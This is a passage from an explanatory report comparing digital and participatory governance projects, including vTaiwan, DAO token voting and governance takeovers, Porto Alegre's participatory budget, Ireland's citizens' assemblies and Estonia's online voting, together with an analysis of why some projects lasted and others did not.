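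MIT Technology Review's *The simple but ingenious system Taiwan uses to crowdsource its laws* (2018) describes how two groups formed within days, one supporting Uber and another, about twice as large, opposing it. Both groups then began looking for comments that the other side would support, and the process ended with seven that nearly everyone approved. These included proposals that private passenger vehicles should be registered and that drivers should be able to work for several companies.

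The government took part from early on. At an August 2015 meeting (transcribed on archive.tw, 2015), a transport ministry official said he had come to listen as well as to state the ministry's position. Audrey Tang, a volunteer who later became Taiwan's digital minister, took the seven points into talks with Uber and the taxi drivers, and the government adopted rules along those lines.

But the conflict continued. One of the seven comments was that the government should set up a "fair regulatory regime", which both sides could support while disagreeing about what was fair. The transport ministry argued in court that Uber was running an unregistered transport business, according to FPRI's *Uber's Taiwan Trauma* (2017). In December 2016 the legislature raised the maximum fine for unlicensed services from 150,000 to 25 million Taiwan dollars, about $780,000, according to a Reuters report in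 Fortune, *Why Uber Is Disappointed by This New Restriction in Taiwan* (2016). Uber came back by working with rental-car companies, and later protested in *Government Must Bear Responsibility for Changing Rules* when the ministry proposed changing the rental-car rules too. The heavy fines were consistent with the consensus, which had called for registration. The consultation found what the two sides agreed on and left the harder questions to the ministry, the courts and the legislature.

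Another early success came to nothing. The finance ministry had spent about four years trying to agree on rules for selling alcohol online. In March 2016 some 450 people discussed the question on vTaiwan and found a solution within weeks. Buyers would pay by credit card and collect the alcohol at a convenience store, where children would find it hard to get. The ministry put this into a bill, but a new president took office and withdrew all the bills awaiting approval, and this one never became law.

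By August 2018 vTaiwan had handled 26 cases, and according to its website, 80 percent had led to "decisive government action". The government did not have to respond to any of them. Jason Hsu, a legislator who had helped to create vTaiwan, called it "a tiger without teeth". Tang said in a conversation on archive.tw (2020) that the number of cases had hardly changed, while a similar process run by civil servants had dealt with 60. Noveck's *Was vTaiwan such a big flop, after all?* quotes Hsu as saying that nobody had used the platform for a major decision since 2018 and that legislators did not take it seriously.

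Taiwan's official petition platform, Join, did much better than vTaiwan. By 2018 nearly 5 million of the country's 23 million people were on it. A government agency that agrees to take part must give a point-by-point answer to any petition with more than 5,000 signatures, and must give reasons if it refuses. This duty does not fully explain Join's success, because Join also has the government's backing and covers subjects such as hospitals and fishing, while the government limited vTaiwan to digital matters.

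vTaiwan still exists, without direct government support. People Powered's *vTaiwan’s hybrid approach to digital deliberation with AI* describes five to seven active volunteers who hold events for about 50 people at a time, most of them well educated and between 20 and 40 years old. They use language models to summarise opinions, which saves work for a team with little money. They still have some influence, and the national human rights commission used some of their results in its advice on a law about AI. When they wanted the government to reconsider a law on fraud, they started a petition on Join.

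*MIT Technology Review* and Noveck both write that 200,000 people took part in vTaiwan, a figure that often appears in praise of the platform. The same People Powered account gives 200,000 as the size of the mailing list in 2020. If the figure came from that list, far fewer people may have taken part at the platform's height, and the fall to 50 people per event is less steep than it looks.

### Why some people take part anyway

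Personal gain cannot explain why 668,872 people voted in Facebook's last ballot, when a binding result was unattainable, or why 54 Pirate Party members each voted more than a thousand times. Some people vote because they think they ought to, some because it is part of being a Pirate or a Five Star supporter, and some because the subject interests them.

People also care about what happens to others, which can make taking part worth much more to them. Suppose the proposal would be worth 100 euros to each of 100,000 residents, a total of 10 million euros. With the same 1 in 1,000 chance of deciding the vote and 10 percent chance that the vote leads to action, half an hour's effort has an expected value of 1,000 euros to the city. A resident who values a stranger's euro at a hundredth of her own would count that as 10 euros, which may be worth half an hour.

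Whether the city acts on the results matters more to a public-spirited user than the original calculation suggested. If the chance that it acts falls from 10 percent to 1 percent, the value she places on taking part falls from 10 euros to 1, and she may well stop. Someone who votes out of party loyalty or enjoys the arguments has less reason to leave. An authority that ignores results may therefore lose the public-spirited people first and keep the partisans and enthusiasts, though none of the five platforms collected the data to test this.

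Low turnout does little harm when the task is narrow. The 450 people who discussed online alcohol sales were a tiny part of Taiwan's population, but they only needed to find a rule that merchants, online shops and worried parents could all accept. Another 10,000 participants might have added little, and parliament would still have checked the result. Low turnout matters more when the result is supposed to express what everyone wants. The 13 percent of Five Star members who voted on the party programme decided what the party stood for on everyone's behalf, and the leaders could present the outcome as the members' decision.

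## What happened when DAOs put governance into code?

Madrid's council and Taiwan's ministries could ignore the results of online votes. In a DAO, the program that counts the votes can also hold the money and carry out the result without an official's approval. This works in DAOs that use it fully. But most token holders never vote, a few wallets usually decide the outcome, and an outsider can sometimes buy enough votes to take the money.

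### From proposal to payment

Most large DAOs run on Ethereum, a blockchain. Thousands of computers keep identical copies of its ledger, which also stores programs called smart contracts. Every computer runs these programs in the same way, so no single operator can change a result.

Suppose a member wants her DAO to pay a programmer $50,000. She submits a proposal containing the exact instruction for the contract to send that sum to the programmer's account. Holders of governance tokens vote for several days, usually with one vote per token. If the proposal wins and holders of enough tokens have voted, the instruction waits in a queue for a fixed time, often about two days. The contract then makes the payment without needing a treasurer's approval.

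*Fairness in Token Delegation* (Messias and Ide, 2025) reports how many proposals reached each stage in several large DAOs. At Compound, a lending service, members had made 393 proposals by June 2025, of which 322 reached the queue and 317 took effect. That is a far higher share than in Madrid, though making a proposal there was much easier.

The designers hoped token holders would no longer have to trust anyone in charge. *Decentralized Autonomous Organization Governance* (2026), a paper in *Management Science*, compares DAOs with companies, whose shareholders worry that managers will serve themselves. A DAO generally has no managers, so the main conflict is between large and small token holders.

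Many DAOs do not go this far. They vote on Snapshot, a website that records votes for free but does not move money. In many of these DAOs, holders must then trust a few people with keys to the treasury to carry out the result.

### The theft from The DAO

The first large DAO, called The DAO, was a venture capital fund without managers. In 2016 it raised over $150 million in ether, Ethereum's currency. Contractors would propose projects, curators would vet them, and investors would vote on which to fund.

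Investors who wanted to leave could use a "split" function, which moved their share into a new "child" DAO. The function sent the money before it reduced the investor's balance. Suppose the contract owes an attacker 100 ether. It sends 100, but before it can set the balance to zero, the attacker's program calls the function again. The balance is still 100, so the contract sends another 100, and so on.

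On 17 June 2016, an attacker exploited a flaw in The DAO's code and took about 3.6 million ether, worth some $53 million and close to a third of the fund, according to WithSecure Labs (2016). Vitalik Buterin, the creator of Ethereum, explained the flaw that day in *CRITICAL UPDATE Re* (2016). Five days before the attack, one of The DAO's creators had written that a similar bug in another project did not put The DAO at risk.

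Fortune (2016) printed part of a letter attributed to the attacker. The writer said they had found a "feature" in the code and had "rightfully claimed 3,641,694 ether". The writer was taking The DAO's promise literally. If the code is the only agreement between the investors, whatever it allows is permitted. The DAO had no court or official who could reject this reading.

### Who decided what to do about it

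The code gave people some time, because nobody could withdraw money from a new child DAO for about 27 days. Ethereum's developers first proposed a "soft fork", a software update that would make the network reject any transaction taking money out of The DAO or its children. The update needed the support of miners, who ran the computers that added entries to the ledger. In *DAO Wars* (2016), the developer Péter Szilágyi wrote that it took "a surprising amount of debate" to reach consensus on such a matter. Four days later, Lange warned in *Security Alert* (2016) that the update had a flaw too. Attackers could use it to make miners run programs without being paid, which would slow the network.

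The next proposal was a "hard fork", which would move the money to a new contract and let investors withdraw one ether for every 100 DAO tokens. Writing for the Ethereum Foundation, Wilcke said in *To fork or not to fork* (2016) that "no decision is the right one" and that the foundation could not make the decision alone. But its developers had to release software that either made the change by default or did not. They chose the default using an online poll, carbonvote, which weighted votes by how much ether people held.

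Nobody had agreed beforehand who should decide. Investors in The DAO wanted their money back, but the fork would affect everyone who used Ethereum. Bank Innovation reported that about 16 percent opposed the fork in the poll. It quoted Buterin as saying that there was no explicit threshold for approval and that neither side wanted to leave the decision to the miners.

The fork took place on 20 July. *Hard Fork Completed* (Buterin, 2016) reported that it moved about 12 million ether and that roughly 85 percent of miners followed it. The fork moved more ether than had been stolen because volunteers had used the same flaw to take the rest of the fund before other attackers could.

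The record of the theft stayed in the ledger after the fork, although people often say that the fork rewrote the ledger's history. The new software moved the ether without the permission of whoever controlled it, which the old rules did not allow. Some users rejected the change and kept the original version running as Ethereum Classic, where the attacker still had the ether.

This was a good outcome for the investors, and most of the network accepted it. But it depended on developers, miners and ether holders agreeing within five weeks through ordinary politics, with no constitution setting out how to decide. They had an unusually strong reason to agree, since The DAO held roughly a seventh of all ether. Ethereum has not made a similar change for victims of later thefts.

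The American securities regulator, the SEC (2017), also applied existing law to The DAO. In July 2017 it concluded that The DAO's tokens were securities and warned that federal law could apply to token sales whatever technology or terminology the sellers used.

### How many people vote, and how many decide

Researchers have since measured participation in hundreds of DAOs. Meneguzzo, Schifanella and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating DAO Sustainability and Longevity Through On-Chain Governance Metrics*, looked at how many members take part. Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, in *On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations*, examined how the rules for voting affect who holds power. The main results, together with those of the two studies already mentioned, are:

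| Study | Sample | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meneguzzo and colleagues | 50 active DAOs, to April 2025 | Members who had ever voted or made a proposal | Median of 4.16% |
| Pahari and colleagues | 48 DAOs with large treasuries, September 2025 | Voting power of the ten largest voters | Over half in 39 of the 48 |
| Messias and Ide | Three of the large DAOs studied, June 2025 | Delegates needed to control half of all delegated votes | 1 at ENS, 13 at Compound, 16 at Uniswap |
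| *Decentralized Autonomous Organization Governance* | 570 DAOs, July 2020 to September 2024 | Votes cast by the three largest voters | Average of 67.6% |

The 4.16 percent figure overstates turnout, because a member who voted once years ago counts as active. The sample also leaves out DAOs that had become inactive. Meneguzzo and colleagues began with a list of 5,999 DAOs, mostly from one public dataset, but only two from that dataset had enough recent voting on the blockchain to include. Smaller DAOs tended to have higher participation.

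However, these figures count wallets, not people. One person can have many wallets, and a single wallet at a cryptocurrency exchange can hold the tokens of thousands of customers. Many wallets also hold only a few dollars' worth of tokens, so their owners have little reason to vote.

Counting tokens instead gives a higher but still low figure. Of the 48 DAOs that Pahari and colleagues studied, 36 require holders to register before voting. On average, holders had registered 21 percent of eligible tokens. In 14 of the 36, more tokens were held in exchanges and lending services than were registered to vote. People put tokens there to trade or earn interest, and usually lose their vote by doing so.

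Letting the exchanges vote would raise turnout but could concentrate voting power further. In 2022 Binance, the largest exchange, registered to vote with tokens at Uniswap, a service for trading cryptocurrencies. After a public outcry, it withdrew the registration and called it a mistake. Lido doesn't require voters to register, and Pahari and colleagues say Binance holds enough tokens there to guarantee the result of a vote. They propose that exchanges pass the votes on to their customers, as stockbrokers can do for shareholders.

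In ENS, which runs a naming system for Ethereum accounts, the one delegate with half the delegated votes may not be an ordinary representative. Pahari and colleagues found that ENS had allowed tokens in its own treasury to register for voting.

These snapshots show that participation is low, but not that it collapsed. There is better evidence that power has become more concentrated in some DAOs. Sharma, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Future of Algorithmic Organization*, studied 100 DAOs and found that voting power had become more unequal in many that provide financial services, including SushiSwap and Lido. It had become more equal in several social and research DAOs. DAOs with tradable tokens had more unequal voting power on average, though the link was less clear once the study accounted for the type of DAO.

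Automatic execution makes a result much more likely to take effect, but small holders still have little reason to vote when three wallets account for two-thirds of the votes cast.

### Whether concentration does harm

A few large holders might govern well, since they have the most to lose. The *Management Science* paper tests this by comparing how concentrated a DAO's votes were one week with how much the deposits in its service grew the next. It measures concentration by squaring each voter's share of the votes and adding up the squares, so one voter with all the votes gives 1 and ten equal voters give 0.1. The average was 0.32, about the same as for three equal voters.

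DAOs grew more slowly when their votes were more concentrated. By one paper's full equation, a typical increase in concentration, of 0.27 from the average, goes with a fall of about 1.2 percentage points in weekly growth. The paper reports a fall of 3.9 points because it leaves out the part of the equation in which the harm levels off as concentration rises. Even 1.2 points is a lot for one week, but something else, such as a loss of confidence in the service, could explain it by driving away both small voters and deposits.

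*Distributed governance and value creation in decentralized autonomous organizations* (Lo Monaco, Momtaz and Vismara, 2025) found some benefits from wider participation. Using data on 26,363 proposals from 457 DAOs, it compared proposals that narrowly passed with those that narrowly failed. A proposal that wins 51 percent probably resembles one that wins 49 percent in most other ways, so any later difference is likely to come from the result. On the day of the vote, a narrow approval raised the return on the DAO's token by 4.7 percentage points compared with a narrow rejection. The gap was about 2.2 points wider when 107 more people voted.

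This supports the idea that approval is worth more when more people take part, but the details are less encouraging. In the same estimates, another hundred votes lowered the return only slightly after an approval, by about 0.3 points, but by about 2.3 points after a rejection. The gap grew because investors reacted worse to rejections with many voters, not because they reacted better to approvals. Close contests were also unusual. Half of the proposals drew four votes or fewer, and most of them passed unanimously. A token's price on one day also reflects investors' expectations, which may differ from what was good for the people using the service.

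### How to buy a treasury

Suppose a DAO has issued 1,000,000 tokens that trade at $10, and its treasury holds $5 million. An attacker proposes to send the whole treasury to herself. The holders who notice the proposal vote against it with 50,000 tokens, and the rest don't vote. She needs 50,001 tokens to win, which cost $500,010. Even if the theft makes her tokens worthless, she gains about $4.5 million.

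She may not even have to buy the tokens. FXStreet (2021) reports Buterin's warning that people can borrow tokens to vote with, gaining power over an organisation without any stake in its future. They can also pay others for their votes. The Defiant explains why small holders might accept. Someone with 100 tokens has $1,000 at risk, but if their vote has a 1 in 10,000 chance of deciding the result, their expected loss from selling it is only ten cents, far less than a $5 bribe.

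| How the attacker gets 50,001 votes | Cost |
|---|---|
| Buys the tokens at $10 each | $500,010 |
| Borrows them for a week at 10% a year | About $960 |
| Pays holders 5 cents per vote | About $2,500 |

In practice buying would cost more, because a large order pushes up the price. Many DAOs also require a minimum turnout, and other holders may notice in time to vote. If they bring another 200,000 votes against her, she needs 250,001 tokens, or more than $2.5 million even at the old price. Similar opposition saved Indexed Finance, a DAO that nearly lost its treasury because so few people were voting. A prominent member raised the alarm, and many holders voted against the proposal at the last minute.

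The *Management Science* paper uses a similar model to find which holders are most dangerous. A holder who already has 30,000 tokens needs to buy only 20,001 more. In the model, the extra cost of trading rises with the square of the amount bought, so buying 40 percent as many tokens as someone who starts with none brings only 16 percent of that cost. A holder with 450,000 tokens would not have to buy any, but the theft could wipe out $4.5 million of her own wealth. The most dangerous holders are therefore those in between, who have enough tokens to make a takeover cheap but too few to lose much from it.

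Real takeovers have used several of these methods. Pahari and colleagues cite a study of 28 attacks on DAOs, ten of which relied on buying tokens on the open market. In April 2022 an attacker used a flash loan to take over Beanstalk, a project that issued a digital currency meant to stay at one dollar. The borrower takes out and repays a flash loan within a single transaction, so the lender needs no collateral. For a few seconds, the loan gave the attacker enough votes to pass an emergency proposal that emptied the project's reserves.

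The takeover at Compound in July 2024 was slower and harder to classify. A group of large holders narrowly passed a proposal to move about $24 million of the DAO's tokens into an investment product the group had designed. Critics called it an attack, while the group said it had followed the rules and wanted holders to earn a return. After negotiations, the group gave up the proposal in exchange for work on another way to reward holders. As with The DAO, people had to settle whether the outcome was legitimate, since the code could establish only that the vote was valid.

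### What the remedies cost

In *Moving beyond coin voting governance* (2021), Buterin groups the remedies into three kinds, all of which DAOs have tried: limiting what votes can do, basing votes on something other than tokens, and making voters bear the consequences of their choices.

**Delegates.** Many DAOs allow delegation, as the German Pirates did. In the example, if delegates reliably voted with 400,000 tokens, the attacker would need at least $4 million. But delegation concentrates power in DAOs too. In a fifth of the DAOs that Pahari and colleagues studied, delegation raised the ten largest voters' share of voting power by at least five percentage points. At Gitcoin, which funds open-source software, it raised their share by 19.5 points.

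The websites where people choose delegates probably contribute to this. Tally, a popular one, lists the delegates with the most votes first, so newcomers see those who are already powerful. Messias and Ide suggest matching holders with delegates who share their interests. One DAO, 0x, lets holders divide their votes among several delegates, and its delegated votes are less concentrated than its direct ones. Buterin has proposed personal AI agents that would vote on holders' behalf, according to *Vitalik Buterin proposes that AI votes for us*, a post by a rival project.

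Counting only tokens that people held before a vote opened stops attackers from voting with tokens borrowed through flash loans. A delay between the vote and the payment gives everyone else time to react, and the 27-day wait in The DAO's code made its rescue possible. But a delay also slows repairs. In 2021 a faulty update made Compound pay out far too many tokens, and under its rules a correction took about a week. A delay also does little good unless somebody can cancel the proposal or holders can withdraw their money.

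Some DAOs have lock-up rules, which let people vote only with tokens they have locked away, so an attacker cannot sell before the damage lowers the price. None of the 15 DAOs with such rules in Pahari and colleagues' sample had suffered a takeover by someone buying tokens. In the *Management Science* data, deposits in DAOs with these rules grew 5.6 to 7.2 percentage points faster per week, though this may be because better-run DAOs are more likely to adopt them.

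At Curve, an exchange, people have to lock their tokens for four years to get the most votes and the largest share of the profits. Many instead hand their tokens to a service called Convex, which locks them permanently and gives the owners a substitute they can sell at any time. The owners keep most of the profits, and Convex gets the votes. The lock-up was meant to give votes to people with a long-term stake, but Convex now controls 53 percent of the voting power at Curve. Similar services control 57 percent at Angle and 65 percent at Balancer.

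Under **quadratic voting**, a person's votes equal the square root of their tokens, so 100 tokens give 10 votes and 10,000 tokens give 100. Suppose the 50,000 tokens against the attacker belong to 500 people with 100 each, who together have 5,000 votes. She would need 5,001² tokens, or about 25 million, to beat them from one wallet, and only a million exist.

But she can open as many wallets as she likes. If she puts one token in each of 5,001 wallets, she gets 5,001 votes for $50,010. The same attack would have cost her $500,010 under ordinary token voting, about ten times as much. Quadratic voting works only if the DAO can tell when several wallets belong to the same person.

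Checking identities has its own drawbacks. Goldfinch, a lending service, requires people to prove who they are before they vote, and holders have registered only 0.43 percent of its issued tokens. Buterin has suggested "proof of humanity" systems that would give each verified person one vote. These would also stop someone from buying thousands of votes through thousands of wallets, but holders would have to trust whoever runs the checks. Sharma and colleagues note that CityDAO, which uses quadratic voting, became less concentrated over time, but they do not show that the voting rule was the cause.

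A small council with a veto can stop a proposal to steal funds even after it has passed a vote. In 2024 ENS gave a council the power to cancel harmful proposals, and set that power to expire after two years. A council that can only veto proposals cannot take the treasury, but it can block a change that would reduce its own power.

Other councils go further and vote on everyone's behalf. The game project Illuvium and ParagonsDAO each elect seven members for six-month terms, so four people can decide any question. Token holders can vote members out when the term ends, but the contract does not transfer power to the winners. The outgoing members have to hand over control of the shared account themselves, so token holders once again have to trust officials.

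### Ending the votes

Some large DAOs have stopped token voting, at least temporarily. In June 2025 the team behind Jupiter, a cryptocurrency exchange, suspended its DAO's votes until the end of the year. The team said trust had broken down and the votes were dividing the community instead of helping it make decisions.

The same month, ApeCoin holders voted to dissolve their DAO and transfer its work to a new organisation, ApeCo. Yuga Labs, the company behind the Bored Ape digital collectibles, had proposed the change and would set up ApeCo. Yuga's chief executive, Greg Solano, complained that the DAO was slow and that much of its business was not serious.

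Both teams objected to the slowness and quarrelling of collective decisions, which automatic execution had not reduced. Neither blamed a hostile takeover. Both also stood to gain freedom of action when the voting stopped, so their criticism of it is not neutral. But the ApeCoin holders voted to end their own voting rights by an overwhelming majority of the tokens cast.

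## What separates the projects that lasted from those that did not?

The earlier failures are easier to explain when compared with four projects that did better, at least for a time: participatory budgeting in the Brazilian city of Porto Alegre, Ireland's citizens' assemblies, Estonia's online voting and a shared house in Los Angeles. France and Iceland also ran careful processes, but their politicians weakened or shelved the results. The clearest difference is whether anyone with power had to act on what participants decided.

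### The rise and decline of Porto Alegre's budget

Participatory budgeting, which Madrid later tried online, began in Porto Alegre in 1989 under a new Workers' Party government. *Porto Alegre* (Abers, Brandão and colleagues, 2018) describes the city's yearly cycle. Residents of each of 16 regions met in open assemblies, proposed works such as sewers and paving, and elected a number of delegates proportional to attendance. The delegates ranked their region's projects. A council of elected residents then divided the money between regions, and the city published a list of every project with its expected cost, though the list had no legal force.

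Porto Alegre's first attempt went badly. Staff pay took 98 percent of the city's revenue in 1989, so in 1990 the city did not build the works residents had asked for, and people lost confidence. *Democratização e desdemocratização na metrópole de Porto Alegre* (Müller and Fedozzi, 2024) reports that the process recovered after tax reform and a new national constitution brought in more money. Up to 2000, the city completed about 96 percent of the chosen works. Attendance grew from 720 people in 1989 to 17,397 in 2002.

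Even at that peak, only about 1.3 percent of the population took part. But in 1998, 30 percent of participants earned less than twice the minimum wage, compared with 11 percent of the city, so the assemblies gave poor residents an unusually large say. They also got results, as sewer connections rose from 46 percent of households in 1989 to 85 percent in 2002.

The city then ran short of money, and the share of projects left undone rose from 5 percent in 1999 to 33 percent in 2003. The Workers' Party lost the 2004 election. The new mayor kept the popular process, as promised, but moved it out of the mayor's office and gave it less money. Abers and colleagues report that the city completed 42 percent of the projects listed from 2005 to 2016.

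The shortage of money explains how the decline began but not why it continued. The city's finances had recovered by 2008. In 2022 the city had a surplus of 516 million reais and spent 2 million on participatory budgeting, less than half a percent of its investment. Funding for participatory budgeting has recovered slightly since. Prefeitura de Porto Alegre's *Proposta Orçamentária para 2025* reserves 20 million reais for it, a little over 2 percent of planned investment.

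Participatory budgeting also suffered setbacks outside Porto Alegre. Belo Horizonte began it in 1993 with about half of the city's investment funds, and Câmara Municipal de Belo Horizonte's *Nota Técnica nº 55/2025* (2025) describes setbacks followed by a recent revival. Many other Brazilian cities dropped participatory budgeting from the mid-2000s, when national rules left them less money to spend freely.

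### Ireland, Estonia and a house in Los Angeles

Ireland's assemblies produced proposals that voters could make binding. A convention of citizens and politicians recommended legalizing same-sex marriage in 2013, and voters approved it in 2015. A later assembly on abortion led to the 2018 vote that removed the ban. The Irish constitution can change only by referendum, so the government could not settle either question alone.

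A referendum also lets people who did not take part in an assembly reject its proposals. In 2015, voters rejected the convention's proposal to let younger people run for president. In 2024, they rejected two amendments on family and care, which the government had reworded from another assembly's proposals.

Conditions in Ireland may also have been easier than they seem. Peixoto argues that institutions are more willing to accept citizen deliberation when it threatens their power less. Abortion was bitterly divisive, but changing the law took no power or money from the government, and politicians had good reason to let someone else take a position first.

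Estonians have been able to vote online since 2005, using a state identity card with a chip. About 2 percent of voters did so that year, and just over half did in the 2023 parliamentary election. Turnout in parliamentary elections stayed at about 62 to 64 percent from 2007 to 2023, so the system mostly changed how people vote rather than whether they vote. In 2017 researchers found a security flaw affecting some 750,000 cards. The government went ahead with that October's online vote, then blocked the affected cards until their holders updated them. Online voting did not depend on a new promise by the government to act on the results, because votes were already legally binding.

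Sage House, a nine-bedroom house in Los Angeles, has run without a manager since 2022. *Cybernetic Governance in a Coliving House* (Kronovet, Frey and DeSimone, 2025) describes its software. Each resident must earn 100 points a month by doing chores, so a full house must earn 900, or about 30 a day. Every chore gains points until someone does it. If the dishes gain six points a day and the yard gains one, washing up after half a day earns three points and clearing the yard after three weeks earns 21. The points for an unpopular chore therefore rise until somebody finds it worth doing, which the technocrats' fixed energy prices could not have achieved.

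Residents adjust these rates by comparing two chores at a time, for example by giving the dishes priority over the yard. Others in the house can vote down a false claim that a chore was done, since they can check for themselves. Residents who earn too few points lose some of their "hearts", symbolic tokens that grow back over time, and the lease allows financial penalties for serious or repeated breaches. The software also handles shared purchases, and more expensive items need more approvals. Residents said they wanted to save for large purchases but spent the whole balance every month until the software added separate named accounts.

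The house was 98 percent occupied, but that is weak evidence that the rules worked, because rooms at below-market rents in Los Angeles would probably fill anyway. Kronovet also co-owns the house and is the software's main developer, and there was no comparison house. Residents still met in person for about 90 minutes a month to deal with what the software missed.

### France and Iceland

France's climate convention brought together 150 people chosen by lot. Over nine months in 2019 and 2020, they worked out how to cut the country's emissions by at least 40 percent from 1990 levels in a socially fair way. President Emmanuel Macron had promised to submit their proposals "without filter" to parliament, a referendum or the regulators. The convention made 149 proposals, and he immediately rejected three of them.

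Other proposals became weaker on the way into law. The convention wanted to end domestic flights on routes where a train took less than four hours, but the 2021 law set the limit at two and a half hours, which affected very few routes. A planned referendum on adding climate protection to the constitution never took place because the two houses of parliament could not agree on the wording. When the members met again in early 2021, they rated the government's use of their proposals 3.3 out of 10 on average. The convention changed French law, but the government and parliament decided how much.

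After Iceland's banks collapsed in 2008, voters elected 25 people to draft a new constitution. The Supreme Court annulled the election over technical faults, but parliament appointed the same people anyway. They posted drafts online and took comments through Facebook and other sites, so people call the result crowdsourced, though the 25 members wrote it. About half the electorate voted in an advisory referendum in October 2012, and two-thirds of them supported using the draft as the basis for a new constitution. Parliament did not adopt it before the 2013 election, which brought the draft's opponents to power.

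Ireland and Iceland both held referendums, but at different stages. Irish politicians approved a specific amendment before the public voted, so a yes vote changed the constitution. In Iceland the public voted first, which left politicians free not to act on the result.

### The projects side by side

The table covers these projects and the earlier ones. "Legibility demand" is how much people had to supply before the system could work.

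| Project | Legibility demand | Capture | Participation | Uptake | Outside shock | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technocracy | Very high, as planned | Built into the plan | Brief fame, small core | None | New Deal, war | Never tried |
| Cybersyn | Low | Engineers and officials in charge | Few workers | Telex used, little else | Coup | Cut short |
| OGAS | Very high, as planned | Ministries protected themselves | None | Computers, no network | None decisive | Never built |
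| Facebook votes | Low | Company set the terms | Under 1% | Only when company agreed | None | Abolished |
| LiquidFeedback | Low | Possible, rarely used | Rose, then fell | Advisory | Party's fortunes | Lost users |
| Rousseau | Low | Leaders set questions | 64% to about 15% | Binding on paper | Split over money | Replaced |
| Decide Madrid | Moderate | Little sign | Proposals fell yearly | 1 in 28,000 | New government | Survives, little effect |
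| vTaiwan | Low | Little sign | Now small | Optional | New government | Survives, marginal |
| Large DAOs | Low | Common | Very low | Often automatic | Takeovers | Mixed |
| Porto Alegre | Moderate | Grew after 2004 | Rose, dipped, recovered | High, then low | Budget crisis, new government | Strong, then hollow |
| Ireland | Low | Government set topics | Small group, then all voters | Binding after referendum | None | Changed the constitution |
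| Estonia | High | No clear sign | Steady | Automatic by law | Card flaw | Lasting |
| Sage House | Low | Owners hold the lease | All residents | Mostly automatic | None | Still running when studied |
| French convention | Low | Government set the task | 150 by lot | Partial | Pandemic | Weakened |
| Iceland | Low | No clear sign | About half of electorate | None | 2013 election | Shelved |

### Testing the explanations

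**Weak technology** helps explain why the planning projects failed, since Cybersyn's warnings came late and Soviet computers were poor. It explains little about why the platforms failed, because their software mostly worked. Porto Alegre did its best work with meetings and printed booklets. The city also tried an online version from 2001 to 2003, and the number of participants fell from 593 to 51. Better access did not keep people participating, although the city launched the online version at a poor time, when public works were already running late, and elected representatives resisted it.

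**Loss of local knowledge** also fits the planning projects best. Porto Alegre's assemblies and Sage House both rely on people who can see the street or sink in question. But Porto Alegre's residents knew as much about their streets in 2010 as in 1995, when far more of their projects got built. The city's demand for legibility did grow later. *Changing Urban Movements Repertoires Following the Erosion of Porto Alegre’s Participatory Budgeting* (Lefebvre, 2024) describes a "menu" of permitted works that the city was offering by 2023, telling residents that these were easier to get than their own ideas. The menu came two decades into the decline, so it can't have started the decline.

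The sociologist Robert Michels argued that large organisations end up under **rule by a few**. In *Political Parties* (1911), he found that a small leadership ran even socialist parties that believed in equality. He argued that large organisations need full-time leaders, who gain skills, contacts and control of information. Ordinary members come to depend on these leaders, who start to protect their own positions. Michels called this the iron law of oligarchy.

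Porto Alegre's budget council fits the theory well after 2004. Councillors had been limited to two terms, and in the 1990s an average of 78 percent of them were new at each election. In 2008 the councillors, with the government's support, voted to end their own term limits. They also required new candidates to have served two years as delegates. From 2010 only about 30 percent of councillors were new. A 2009 survey found that 52 percent of participants wanted limits on re-election and 35 percent did not.

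But this happened years after delivery had begun to fall, so it cannot be the original cause. Müller and Fedozzi suggest that the fall in delivery may instead have contributed to it, because experienced leaders thought they could compete better for scarce funds. The case also weakens the claim that oligarchy is an iron law, since a term limit held oligarchy off for over a decade, until the people the limit restrained got the chance to remove it. Ireland's assemblies avoid much of the problem by disbanding when they finish, though this leaves nobody to press the government afterwards.

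**Hostile outside force** ended Cybersyn, but elsewhere elections did more damage. New governments dropped projects in Madrid, withdrew a bill in Taiwan, underfunded Porto Alegre's participatory budget and let Iceland's draft constitution lapse. Calling an elected government a hostile force would be misleading, since voters may have wanted the change. A process that depends on one party's goodwill will probably face an election that could end it within a few years.

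Legal protection does not ensure that a project lasts. Porto Alegre's list of works had no legal force in its best decade. A later law put the list into the budget that the city's legislature approves. This authorised the spending, but the money did not go out, and 91 percent of the works due from 2013 to 2016 were late.

**Lack of uptake** fits the table best. Ireland, Estonia and Sage House all turn decisions into action in ways that officials cannot easily block, and Porto Alegre did well while the city built what people chose. DAOs are the main exception, since many carry out votes automatically and still have few voters. People apparently need some influence over the decision as well as confidence that somebody will act on it.

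However, part of this match is circular. The French and Icelandic processes count as disappointments because their results had little uptake, so they are not evidence that low uptake causes disappointment. The explanation is informative only for outcomes defined separately from uptake, such as whether people kept participating.

### How often governments say yes

Adoption rates vary widely, mostly because they are calculated from proposals at different stages. Porto Alegre completed 82 percent of listed projects before 2005, and Madrid carried out one proposal in 28,000. But residents' delegates and the council had already matched Porto Alegre's list to the available money, while Madrid's total included every idea anyone submitted. A fair comparison would start at the same stage, for example with proposals that had passed a vote and were within the city's powers.

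Research in Spain comes closer to this. Font, Pasadas del Amo and Smith describe a project that followed 611 proposals from 39 participatory processes in 25 municipalities, to see which became policy and which officials changed or ignored. Peixoto cites the project's main analysis, *Cherry-picking participation* (Font, Smith and colleagues, 2017), for the warning that governments pick the easiest proposals. Porto Alegre's early record is impressive partly because sewers and roads were difficult choices, since they were expensive and moved money towards poorer districts.

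### Does participation fall before uptake or after it?

In Porto Alegre, the city's follow-through on participants' decisions declined before attendance did. The share of unfinished works doubled from 1999 to 2000 and again by 2001, while attendance grew until 2002 and then dropped. In the surveys that Müller and Fedozzi report, the share of participants who were usually satisfied with the city's explanations of what it had done fell from 61 percent in 2002 to 40 percent in 2009.

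Lefebvre interviewed 20 people in the district of Partenon, many of them longtime activists, and heard the same account. Taking part meant going to monthly evening meetings and paying bus fares, which stopped being worthwhile once the public works stopped coming. One former coordinator said people stayed away "because they're going to waste their time", though he was not neutral, having worked for the Workers' Party government.

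Other causes could have produced the drop in attendance. In 2002 the city went from two rounds of assemblies a year to one, which gave people fewer chances to attend. Success may also have reduced attendance, as one of Lefebvre's interviewees thought, since residents who had got their water and sewers had less to ask for.

The later figures are harder to explain. By 2014 attendance was back at its 2002 level, although delivery of promised projects was close to its worst. Abers and colleagues describe attendance as relatively stable and say the quality of participation suffered. Müller and Fedozzi link the recovery to a partial return of investment. People may have responded to the city's promises, since it takes years to learn that a road won't be built. Some of Lefebvre's interviewees also kept attending a process they criticised, partly to stop the city from closing it and partly to confront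 officials.

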